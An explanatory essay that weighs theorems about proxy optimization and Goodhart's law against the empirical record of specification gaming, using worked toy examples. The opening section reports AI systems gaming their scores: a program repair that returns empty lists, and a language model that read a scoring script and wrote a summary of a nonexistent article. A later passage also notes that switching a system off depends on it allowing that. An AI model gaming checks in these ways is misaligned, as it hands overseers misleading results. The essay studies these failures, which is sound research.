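# Do theorems about proxy optimization make the record of specification gaming redundant?

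## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Specification gaming, often called reward hacking, is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score on a measurable objective but fails the objective's purpose. It appears in AI systems built in very different ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes of it from evolutionary search, which copies candidate programs with random changes and keeps the copies that score best. In one, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used an evolutionary system called GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained nothing out of order.

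Language models do similar things. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 a batch of data-entry tasks, one of which was to summarize an article whose file was empty. The model opened the scoring script, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and wrote a summary of the nonexistent article. Newer models still do this. According to a November 2026 report in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated on ordinary tasks in 8.0% of runs.

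Today's leading AI systems are all built with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Deep learning may be replaced by a successor paradigm, a future way of building capable AI that differs in kind from it. Should we expect systems built that way to game their objectives too?

### Two routes to a forecast

One can argue by induction that a new kind of optimizer is likely to game its objective. Evolved programs have done so, and so have agents trained by reinforcement learning, meaning by trial and error with a numerical reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions one such agent, a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Language models have also gamed their objectives. These three kinds of optimizer have little in common, so a fourth can be expected to do the same.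 Lehman and colleagues lean towards this argument when they suggest that evolutionary surprise "may indeed be a universal property of all complex evolving systems", though their evidence is a hand-picked set of 32 anecdotes.

The deductive route makes the count unnecessary. Several theorems describe what happens when an optimizer pushes hard on an imperfect measure, and their statements mention neither evolution nor neural networks. If such a theorem covers every strong optimizer, it covers the successor paradigm too, and the empty list doesn't matter. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) states this view about as strongly as anyone, calling reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", although it more modestly names the idea the Proxy Compression *Hypothesis*. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*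 (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does prove a theorem. It shows that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues virtually any fixed objective about outcomes will bring about a catastrophe. The paper also says that most known cases of reward hacking are benign, so the theorem predicts a much worse outcome than extrapolating from those cases would.

### A cleaning robot

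A toy example from Skalse and colleagues illustrates the terms needed to follow the deductive argument. A household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. These values are the **true objective**, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The robot's software uses a simpler score, one point for each room cleaned. This score is the **proxy**, the measurable quantity that the robot optimizes in place of the true objective.

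Reinforcement-learning theory describes the robot's situation as a **Markov decision process**. The ingredients are a set of states (where the robot is, which rooms are clean, how much battery it has left), a set of actions (move, clean), probabilities for the state it starts in, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the earlier history makes no difference. A **policy** is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state, possibly at random with given probabilities. Because chance plays a part, the same policy can collect different totals on different runs, and theorists therefore compare policies by **expected return**, the average discounted total:

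J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. In this example, γ is 1, so the rewards add up. The battery lasts long enough for the attic and the bedroom together, or for the kitchen alone, and the robot tosses a fair coin to choose. Under the proxy, which counts rooms, its expected return is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. Under the owner's values, the same policy has an expected return of ½ × 2.5 + ½ × 3 = 2.75. Only the reward function differs between the two calculations.

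An **optimizer** is any process that moves towards higher proxy scores. Evolution, planning, and generating a hundred answers and keeping the top-scoring one all qualify. So does gradient training, which repeatedly nudges a network's parameters in the direction that raises the score. Skalse and colleagues stress that an optimizer need only tend towards higher scores, not reach the maximum.

**Optimization pressure** is how far the optimizer pushes the proxy above its starting value. The literature has no common unit for it, and a theorem about one kind of pressure doesn't automatically hold for another. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, train agents with a bonus for random behaviour, weighted by a number α, and define pressure as e^(−α), which approaches 1 as the bonus disappears. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an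 application to value alignment*, select the top fraction of a large pool of candidates by proxy score, so pressure rises as the fraction shrinks. Marklund and colleagues study the extreme case, in which an agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

### What the deductive route assumes

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. *Mathematics.* If a proxy departs from the true objective in a certain way, in a certain kind of environment, and an optimizer applies at least a certain pressure to the proxy, then a certain bad outcome follows.
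2. *Bridging premise.* The proxy for the successor system departs from the true objective in that way.
3. *Bridging premise.* The successor system acts in that kind of environment, with the options that the theorem assumes.
4. *Bridging premise.* The successor system, or the process that produces it, applies at least that much pressure to that proxy.
5. *Conclusion, by logic alone.* The bad outcome follows for the successor system.

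A bridging premise is a factual claim that a real system meets an assumption of a theorem. A proof can't establish this claim, so someone has to check the system or give another reason to believe it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* sets out a philosophical argument that similarly combines a theorem with a premise the theorem can't establish. The theorem shows that maximizing a proxy drives everything the proxy omits down to its lowest possible level. The premise that this is bad needs separate support, and Neth spends much of the paper looking for it.

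The bridging premises are easy to check for the cleaning robot, because the owner can read the software and knows what a clean kitchen is worth. They are harder to check for real systems, and the claim that these systems optimize the proxy at all deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. For GenProg, the claim is true by construction, because programs that passed more tests left more offspring. It is not true by construction for Claude Sonnet 3.7, because the scoring script in the data-entry experiment was part of a test, and a good score there had no effect on the model. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, notes in a footnote that models under evaluation receive no reward for their scores, so when they cheat, the cheating is evidence of what they learned in training. A theorem about optimizing a proxy may well describe that training,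 but applying it to the fabricated summary requires a further claim about how habits from training carry over to new tasks, which the theorem does not supply. Neth notes that it is controversial even to model AI systems as maximizers of a utility function.

### Four strengths of conclusion

The "bad outcome" in the argument could be almost anything. Some theorems show only that the proxy gets at least one comparison backwards, while others show that the true objective falls without limit. Four strengths cover the range:

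- **Misordering.** The proxy ranks some pair of behaviours opposite to the true objective. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ for which J(π) < J(π′) on the proxy while J(π) > J(π′) on the true objective. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward function "hackable" when such a pair exists within a given set of policies.
- **Shortfall.** The behaviour that maximizes the proxy is worse than the best one available.
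- **Net loss.** Optimizing the proxy leaves the true objective lower than at the starting point or under some reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this.
- **Severe loss.** Optimizing the proxy drives the true objective below a stated disaster threshold, or arbitrarily low. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by a threshold of this kind.

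The robot can show each of these without showing the next. In every row of the table, the proxy is the number of rooms that register as clean and the owner's disaster threshold is −10.

| What the robot can do | True value at the start | Plan that maximizes the proxy | True value of that plan | Best true value available | Strongest conclusion that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms | 0 (cleans nothing) | All three rooms | 5.5 | 5.5 | Misordering |
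| Clean attic and bedroom, or kitchen alone | 1 (cleans the attic) | Attic and bedroom | 2.5 | 3 | Shortfall |
| Clean attic and bedroom, or kitchen alone | 3 (cleans the kitchen) | Attic and bedroom | 2.5 | 3 | Net loss |
| The same, or flood the house, which registers as three clean rooms | 3 (cleans the kitchen) | Flood the house | −50 | 3 | Severe loss |

In the first row, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points, worth 2.5 to the owner) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1 point, worth 3). This does no lasting harm if the robot has enough battery for the whole house, because cleaning everything ranks highest by both measures. But a search that stopped halfway might still have switched from the kitchen to the other two rooms. Skalse and colleagues define hackability by comparing pairs of policies for roughly this reason. Reinforcement learning often fails to find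 the optimal policy, so they want a guarantee that also holds for the policies reached along the way.

The second and third rows end with the same plan and differ only in where the robot began. In an example from Neth, maximizing one fixed proxy always ends at a true value of about 4.25, which is an improvement for anyone who starts at 4 and a loss for anyone who starts at 6. A claim of net loss therefore means little without a stated baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues use a "base policy", which for a chatbot could be the model before reinforcement learning. They need a baseline because, as they point out, a system that optimizes a proxy and produces mediocre work hasn't obviously hacked anything. Of these two rows, only the third is reward hacking by their definition.

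The stronger conclusions mostly imply the weaker ones. A severe loss is also a net loss if the starting point was above the threshold. If maximizing the proxy produces a net loss, there is also a shortfall, since the starting behaviour was available and better. A shortfall implies a misordering unless the proxy ties the chosen behaviour with the better one. For example, a proxy that gave every plan the same score would never rank any pair backwards, but the robot could still settle on a terrible plan. The weaker conclusions don't imply the stronger ones. A proof of misordering, however general, doesn't show whether optimizing the proxy will make anyone worse off.

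### Goodhart's remark and four mechanisms

The failure of a proxy under pressure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which proxies fail, though it acknowledges in a footnote that these don't match what Goodhart was originally discussing. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the true objective plus random noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects lucky noise. The winners are still better than average but less good than their scores suggest, so this mechanism by itself causes a shortfall, not a net loss. *Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes into a region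 where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In *causal* Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the link between proxy and objective, as when a teacher raises scores by altering the marks, which doesn't improve what students learn. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. The standard example is the possibly apocryphal story that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

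El-Mhamdi and Hoang grade the damage on a different scale, which is easy to confuse with the four strengths. They call Goodhart's law weak when, among the top-scoring candidates, a higher proxy score brings no more of the true objective, and strong when it brings less. In the infinite version, the expected true value falls without limit, which is severe loss. Strong Goodhart need not be net loss, because it compares the very highest scorers with those just below them, and both groups may still be better than a candidate picked at random from the pool.

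## Proxies that leave something out when resources are limited

The cleaning robot's score counted every room, but many measures leave out something that matters, as test scores leave out curiosity and step counts leave out sleep. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when an optimizer maximizes such a measure and resources are limited. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already said informally, in a remark that Neth quotes, that an optimizer whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

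In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers called **attributes**. Each attribute measures something a human cares about, and more is always better. The rest of the model has four parts:

- The **true utility** U(s) of a state s rises whenever any attribute rises.
- The **cost** C(s) also rises with every attribute. A state is affordable only if C(s) ≤ 0, so C works as a budget.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ, a floor that it can't go below.
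- The **proxy** depends on only J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises with each of those. The others are the **unmentioned attributes**.

All of these functions are continuous. The optimizer starts in a state that the resource limits allow and moves through other such states as its proxy score rises towards the highest attainable value. The model doesn't specify the path, so it covers any optimizer that brings the proxy to its maximum.

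Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content on a social network. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. True utility is highest when each number is 5, for a total of 20. But well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy made of revenue and engagement. If the proxy is the sum of these two, it peaks when each is about 7.07 and the other two are zero, which gives a true utility of about 14.1. A platform that began with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total of 16, would end up worse off. In the paper's simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where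 it started, whichever two attributes go into the proxy.

### Why the unmentioned attributes fall to the floor

Theorem 1 of the paper covers the general case. If the optimization settles at some state s\*, then every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is short and works by contradiction:

1. Suppose s\* has the highest attainable proxy score, but some unmentioned attribute k is still above its floor.
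2. Lower k slightly. The proxy score doesn't change, because the proxy doesn't depend on k. The cost goes down, because every attribute costs something.
3. There is now a little room in the budget. Because the cost function is continuous, some attribute j that the proxy does include can rise slightly without breaking the budget.
4. The proxy score rises with j. The new state is therefore affordable and scores higher than s\*, which contradicts the first step.

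This argument doesn't use true utility. Neth points out that the theorem therefore also covers a proxy whose only link to the true objective is a past correlation, as when someone cares only about x but measures only y. Once an optimizer maximizes y, x falls to its minimum and the correlation disappears.

Theorem 1 depends mostly on its assumptions about how attributes use resources. In a review published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a referee complained that the "strict increase assumptions are doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader could miss this. Step 2 fails for any attribute that takes no resources to keep. If the cleaning robot's owner likes it blue, and the paint uses no battery, then a robot that maximizes clean rooms will stay blue. The step also fails if the unmentioned attribute helps to produce one that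 the proxy includes. A social network whose users leave when the community turns nasty will lose ad revenue too, so an optimizer of revenue would preserve some well-being. To apply Theorem 1 to a real system, one must therefore also assume that the neglected attribute competes with the measured ones for resources until it reaches its minimum.

The theorem also doesn't show that the final state is bad. The example from Neth in which every run ends at a true value of about 4.25 illustrates this. It has two attributes, say happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can go below 0, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The table shows one possible route from (3, 3), where y stays constant until the budget runs out.

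| Happiness x (the proxy) | Beauty y | Cost 2ˣ + 2ʸ | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing x therefore always produces a shortfall, but it produces a net loss only from some starting points, such as (3, 3). From (2, 2) it produces a small gain.

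The harm also depends on when the optimizer stops. On this route the true value stays at 6 or above until x reaches 4, four-fifths of the way from 3 to its maximum. Almost all the harm comes at the end, where giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 to happiness. An optimizer that stopped a little early would have done no harm. Theorem 1 describes only the end of the process, and Neth notes that it doesn't show how quickly an optimizer gets there without further assumptions about how the optimizer moves.

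### How bad it can get

The paper's strongest claim, that optimizing an incomplete proxy leads to "arbitrarily low overall utility", comes from Theorem 2. The theorem depends on two definitions.

Optimization is **u-costly**, for some number u, if pushing the proxy to its highest attainable value guarantees that true utility ends up at u or lower. If the proxy keeps returning to its maximum without settling there, true utility only has to keep returning to u or lower. A set of states is **compact** if it is closed and bounded, meaning that it includes its edges and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction.

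The theorem then concerns the set of states that satisfy the budget and are worth at least u, ignoring the lower bounds. This set is compact for every number u if and only if the following holds: for every u, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the lower bound bₖ is below B.

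Compactness roughly means that going too far in any direction either takes more resources than are available or makes the world undesirable. It can follow from diminishing returns, where the more there is of an attribute, the less true utility another unit of resources spent on it adds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is enough if the return falls towards zero, utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the resources needed per extra unit of each attribute never drop below some positive amount.

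The proof that compactness leads to harm uses the same trade as Theorem 1. Because the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact, some state in it has the highest proxy score. If the lower bound on k is low enough, lowering k slightly from that state and raising j gives a new state with a higher proxy score than any state in the set. The state that maximizes the proxy must therefore have utility below u.

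The size of the harm depends on how low the floor is. In the happiness and beauty example, if beauty could fall to −10, maximizing x would end at a true value of about −5.7. With a floor of −100, it would end at about −95.7. Happiness can never exceed about 4.33, and losing the extra 90 units of beauty raises it by less than 0.0001. A low enough floor allows the harm to reach any threshold of disaster, but the harm is limited for any given floor, and the theorem doesn't establish where the floors are in the real world. An optimizer that ignores proxy gains of 0.0001 would also stop before reaching a floor of −100, so a forecast of severe loss needs a premise about the optimizer's precision as well as one about floors.

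The referee who complained about the assumptions also thought Theorem 2 amounted to little more than the claim that going arbitrarily far does unlimited harm unless there is a way to go arbitrarily far without that harm. That's a bit unkind, since the theorem identifies exactly which combinations of values and budgets allow this. But it is a fair warning that much of the conclusion was already in the premises.

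The "if and only if" can also mislead in the other direction. When compactness fails, some proxy avoids the problem, but it need not be the one the designer has. In Neth's example of such a failure, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Maximizing y also maximizes true utility. But suppose the designer could measure only x. If the floor under y is b, maximizing x gives x = 5 − b and a true utility of 5 + b, which falls without limit as the floor drops.

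### Neth's objections and two replacement conditions

Neth finds compactness too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that maximizing the proxy leaves anyone worse off. The happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) gains from maximizing the proxy, because beauty can't fall below zero and the process stops before they end up worse off.

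The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any true utility with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose that no state is worth less than 0, and take u = 0. Every affordable state is then worth at least u, so the relevant set contains all of them. Because the set ignores the lower bounds, it includes states with one attribute arbitrarily low, so it isn't compact. Neth gives an example in which the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) rescales x + y to lie between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, and maximizing x does the same damage as before, but compactness no longer holds. This is odd, because a condition that explained why proxies fail shouldn't depend on the choice of scale.

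Both replacements that Neth proposes lean on Theorem 1 and add a premise about what is valuable:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state that maximizes true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned attribute is above its floor at the start, and every affordable state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than the start.

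Under Minimal Balance, maximizing the proxy falls short of the best achievable true value, because it puts every unmentioned attribute at its minimum and no best state has them all there. Under Actual Balance, maximizing the proxy leaves the true value lower than at the start, because every feasible state with those attributes at their minimums is worse than the starting state. In the example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the true value is 6 and no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2). Neither condition depends on the scale used to measure true value, since Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best and Actual Balance only on how states rank.

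These conditions make it clearer what the argument depends on, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. If losing all of some attribute would leave people worse off whatever they got in return, then a proxy that reduces that attribute to its minimum will obviously leave them worse off. Neth supports the assumption by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is usually some reason for the way things are.

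That support gets weaker as systems become more capable, because whether Actual Balance holds depends partly on what they can achieve with their resources. If the budget in the example rose from 20 to 100, as it might with a much more productive technology, maximizing x would end at about 6.63. That beats the starting value of 6, so Actual Balance would no longer hold at (3, 3) and there would be no net loss. But the best achievable state would now be worth 11.3, so the shortfall would nearly double, from 2.4 to 4.7. A more powerful optimizer of the same bad proxy can therefore leave everyone better off than they were and still fall further short of what was possible. The new technology could also have the opposite effect, if it lowered the minimum level of beauty instead of raising the budget.

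Neth uses the size of the shortfall to judge whether a proxy is worth replacing. Finding and maximizing the true objective is worthwhile if doing so would use up less value than the shortfall. Otherwise the proxy is the better choice, even though it fails.

### Proxies that include everything and weigh it wrongly

Neth observes that even a proxy that includes every attribute can be too simple, for example if it weights them all equally, as the cleaning robot's score did.

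*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) analyzes such "tradeoff proxies". Like the true utility, a tradeoff proxy rises with every attribute, but it may trade one attribute against another at different rates. Maximizing it at least leads to the **Pareto frontier**, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. The paper's theorem applies when the attainable values of the attributes have upper and lower limits. For a given threshold η, fully optimizing some tradeoff proxy takes true utility to η or below exactly when some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. In the paper's example, an AI system runs a restaurant using a proxy that rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some weighting of the two, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and abandon satisfaction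 entirely.

The happiness and beauty example shows this result with the original budget of 20. A proxy of x + 0.05y includes beauty but still peaks at (4.25, 0), the same point as the proxy without beauty. A proxy of x + 0.5y undervalues beauty by half, yet its peak has a true value of 6.47, less than 3% below the best possible. So including an attribute doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and getting its weight badly wrong can do little harm. Cross and colleagues prove only that bad tradeoff proxies exist. They state that calculating the probability of getting one would require a distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which their model doesn't include.

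### Limited impact and changing proxies

In Theorem 1, the optimizer takes resources from attributes the proxy doesn't mention. As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the optimizer to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The designer uses the true utility with those attributes held fixed as the proxy, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Keeping those attributes fixed is difficult. Another referee on NeurIPS's page gave the example of a growing tree whose height isn't in the proxy. The robot would have to keep cutting the tree back, since no unmentioned attribute may change, even for the better.

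Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals, the human checks the state of the world and either gives the optimizer a new proxy or switches it off. On its own this achieves nothing, because in the worst case the optimizer destroys a huge amount of some unmentioned attribute for a tiny proxy gain before the human can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an *efficient* optimizer, one that takes from unmentioned attributes only what it needs for the attributes in the proxy.

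With that assumption, the human should choose the attributes with the highest **sensitivity**, the true utility gained by putting slightly more resources into an attribute. At the state (4, 2) in the happiness and beauty example, the budget is exhausted, and a unit of resources adds four times as much true utility when it goes to beauty as when it goes to happiness. If the human makes beauty the proxy, the optimizer shifts resources from happiness to beauty, and true utility rises from 6 to a peak of 6.64, where both attributes equal 3.32. The human then has to stop the optimizer, because it would otherwise keep increasing beauty until it reached (0, 4.25), the reverse of the original failure.

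The two remedies also work together. If the human always chooses the most and the least sensitive attributes as the proxy, and the optimizer holds everything else fixed, the process converges to the best state the resources allow. This requires that utility has no increasing returns (U is concave) and that marginal cost never falls (C is convex).

Neth doubts that anyone could follow this recipe. Choosing the right attributes requires measuring how sensitive true utility is to each one, and people use proxies because they can't measure true utility. Holding the unmentioned attributes fixed requires measuring those too. Neth prefers a more relaxed strategy of picking the best available proxy, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, and looking for a better one. This requires knowing only whether true utility is going up or down, which is much easier, but still hard if the harm arrives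 late or something else is causing the decline. The strategy also requires an AI system that lets people switch it off.

### Teachers, builders and unmeasured work

Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. In a **principal–agent** model, a principal such as an employer hires an agent such as a worker and can't fully observe what the agent does. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extends this model to jobs with several parts. It starts from the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to work harder only at whatever was on the test and to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

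The model supports the opponents' position under stated conditions. A homeowner hires a builder, who can divide attention between care and courtesy, which nobody can measure, and finishing on time, which can be measured. The job is worthless without some care. Both kinds of attention are equally tiring. The builder has enough goodwill to work up to a certain amount without any incentive, and will divide that effort however the homeowner asks.

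Under a fixed wage, the homeowner gets a sensible mixture of speed and care. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, however small, the builder puts all their effort into speed, because only speed earns extra pay, and the job is worth nothing. Rewarding the proxy therefore leaves the homeowner worse off than paying the fixed wage alone, so the best bonus is zero, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

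The result depends on the two tasks competing for attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the opposite case, in which teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, and there the argument for rewarding test scores is stronger. The social network that needs contented users to sell advertising is the same kind of exception.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this lesson to AI. It is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly and hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. The designer may do better to reward speed less than the measurements would allow, so that the weaker reward for making room still has some effect. The paper calls errors in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", as gaps in contracts are. The fixed wage is harder to apply to AI. It works because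 the builder already has goodwill, whereas a reinforcement learner that gets the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that human agents come with their own preferences, while an AI system's goal is set by its designer.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build on the multi-task model and claim much more for it. They describe reward hacking as a "structural equilibrium" that appears under any method of alignment training, and they want to derive it from axioms that no alignment researcher would deny:

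1. The quality of an AI system's work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The system's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. Its effort is limited.
5. When it has several tools that it can combine, the number of quality dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

The main result uses only the first four, but it also needs something that isn't on the list. Wang and Huang call it the *behavioural regularity assumption*. The system behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the quality of its work on each dimension, where quality rises with effort at a diminishing rate. For a dimension that the evaluation measures, the weight is

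λr + (1 − λ)w,

and for one that it doesn't measure, the weight is

(1 − λ)w.

Here w is how much the designer values the dimension, and r is how much the evaluation rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, rather than the designer's aims, which the system has partly absorbed. The paper proves from this that unmeasured dimensions get too little effort and that the work's total value is lower than it could be.

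For example, suppose a system has 100 units of effort to divide between two dimensions that the designer values equally, with w = 1 for both. Quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation measures only one dimension and rewards it with r = 1, and λ is 0.5. The measured dimension then has a weight of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the unmeasured one has a weight of 0.5. The best plan divides effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, 1 to 0.25, so the system puts 80 units into the measured dimension and 20 into the other. The designer gets √80 + √20 ≈ 13.4. An even split would have given √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1, about 5% more.

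This shortfall is a net loss only if the system was doing better before. A system that divided its effort perfectly but had only 90 units would also produce about 13.4, so if training on the flawed evaluation raises a system's useful effort from 90 units to more than 100, the designer comes out ahead despite the distortion. The shortfall is also limited in this case, because even as λ approaches 1 and the system nearly abandons the unmeasured dimension, the value falls only to 10, about 29% below the best. Quality never drops below zero in this model, so the system can neglect a dimension but can't do damage. Worse outcomes appear in the paper only as conjectures about systems capable enough to degrade the evaluation itself.

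The axioms also don't lead to the conclusion as directly as the paper suggests. The paper treats Axiom 2 as undeniable because no finite evaluation can record every aspect of quality, but the designer doesn't need such a record. The true objective in the model is a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions. An evaluation that reported only that sum would reduce two dimensions to one, which satisfies Axiom 2, and would still lead the system to divide its effort evenly. The distortion comes from the assumption, introduced in the formula for the weights, that some dimensions get no reward. This is often true of real evaluations, but it has to be checked for each one because it doesn't follow from evaluations being finite.

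Wang and Huang's argument from Axiom 5 has a similar gap. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools bring at least 55 dimensions of quality and a hundred tools bring at least 5,050. Unless the resources for evaluation grow as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions covered shrinks towards zero. They infer that reward hacking gets worse without bound. But their main result doesn't link the damage to the share of dimensions covered, and in the small case above, covering a smaller share can go with less damage. The strength of the reward on the measured dimension matters at least as much. Suppose that system has 100 equally valued dimensions instead of two, with still only one measured and everything else unchanged. The measured dimension now takes about 4% of the effort instead of the optimal 1%, and the total value is only about 0.5% below the best possible. If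 the reward on that dimension then rises from 1 to 100, the total value is about 80% below the best possible.

λ is hard to determine for a system that nobody has built yet. Wang and Huang describe it as a fact about behaviour, estimated by comparing what a system does with and without evaluation. They also suggest testing the behavioural regularity assumption by checking whether a system's choices under different budgets are consistent enough to count as maximizing anything. Both methods need a working system to experiment on.

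## Why unhackable reward functions are rare, and what that rarity means

The theorem about neglected attributes depends on an assumption about how those attributes use resources. Skalse and colleagues prove a result that needs no such assumption and holds in every finite Markov decision process. Unless a proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or gives every policy the same score, it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order. The theorem establishes only this misordering, though readers can easily take it to show more.

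### Hackable and unhackable pairs

A proxy and a true reward are a **hackable** pair, as defined earlier, if they rank any two policies from a given set in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is **unhackable**, and switching policies within that set can never lower the true return if it raises the proxy return. Ties don't count as opposite orders, so a pair can be unhackable even if one reward function ranks two policies equally and the other doesn't.

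Two kinds of unhackable pair are uninteresting. In the first, the reward functions are **equivalent**, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, for example when one is double the other. In the second, one of the reward functions is **trivial**, meaning it gives all policies the same return, so its return can't fall when the other's rises or rise when the other's falls. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist, because a designer would like a proxy that is simpler than the true objective and still safe to optimize.

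The cleaning robot seems to provide one. Suppose the owner now values each of the three rooms at 1, the battery lasts for the whole house, and the proxy counts the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen. In the notation of the paper, the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. The robot has eight possible plans:

| Proxy score | Plans | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0 |
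| 0 | Kitchen | 1 |
| 1 | Attic, or bedroom | 1 |
| 1 | Attic and kitchen, or bedroom and kitchen | 2 |
| 2 | Attic and bedroom | 2 |
| 2 | All three rooms | 3 |

Moving to a higher proxy score never lowers the true value, so the pair is unhackable even though the owner left out a third of what matters. A proxy that counted only the attic would be hackable, because it would rank the attic alone (worth 1) above the bedroom and kitchen together (worth 2). Skalse and colleagues offer a rough rule that leaving details out is fine if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail the proxy keeps.

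If the robot can also act at random, the pair of reward functions becomes hackable, although neither function has changed. One new policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing, so its expected return is 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the random policy above cleaning the kitchen, while the true reward ranks it below.

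The same thing happens with pass marks. Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 50, and three students score 90, 50 and 40. Pass or fail is a coarser measure than the score, but it never ranks a lower score above a higher one. A fourth student is equally likely to get 90 or 40. This student's average of 65 is better than a reliable 50, but they pass only half the time, while the student who scores 50 always passes. Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a bell curve as the true reward and a step function as the proxy.

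### The mixing argument

Expected return has a simple structure that makes these reversals hard to avoid. A policy's **visit count** for a state and an action is the expected number of times that it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. If F(s, a) is the visit count, then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. It works like a shopping bill, with rewards as prices and visit counts as quantities. A proxy and a true objective are two price lists for the same basket. Return is linear in the visit counts, so a policy that tosses a coin between two plans has a basket halfway between theirs, and it pays a bill halfway between theirs on both lists.

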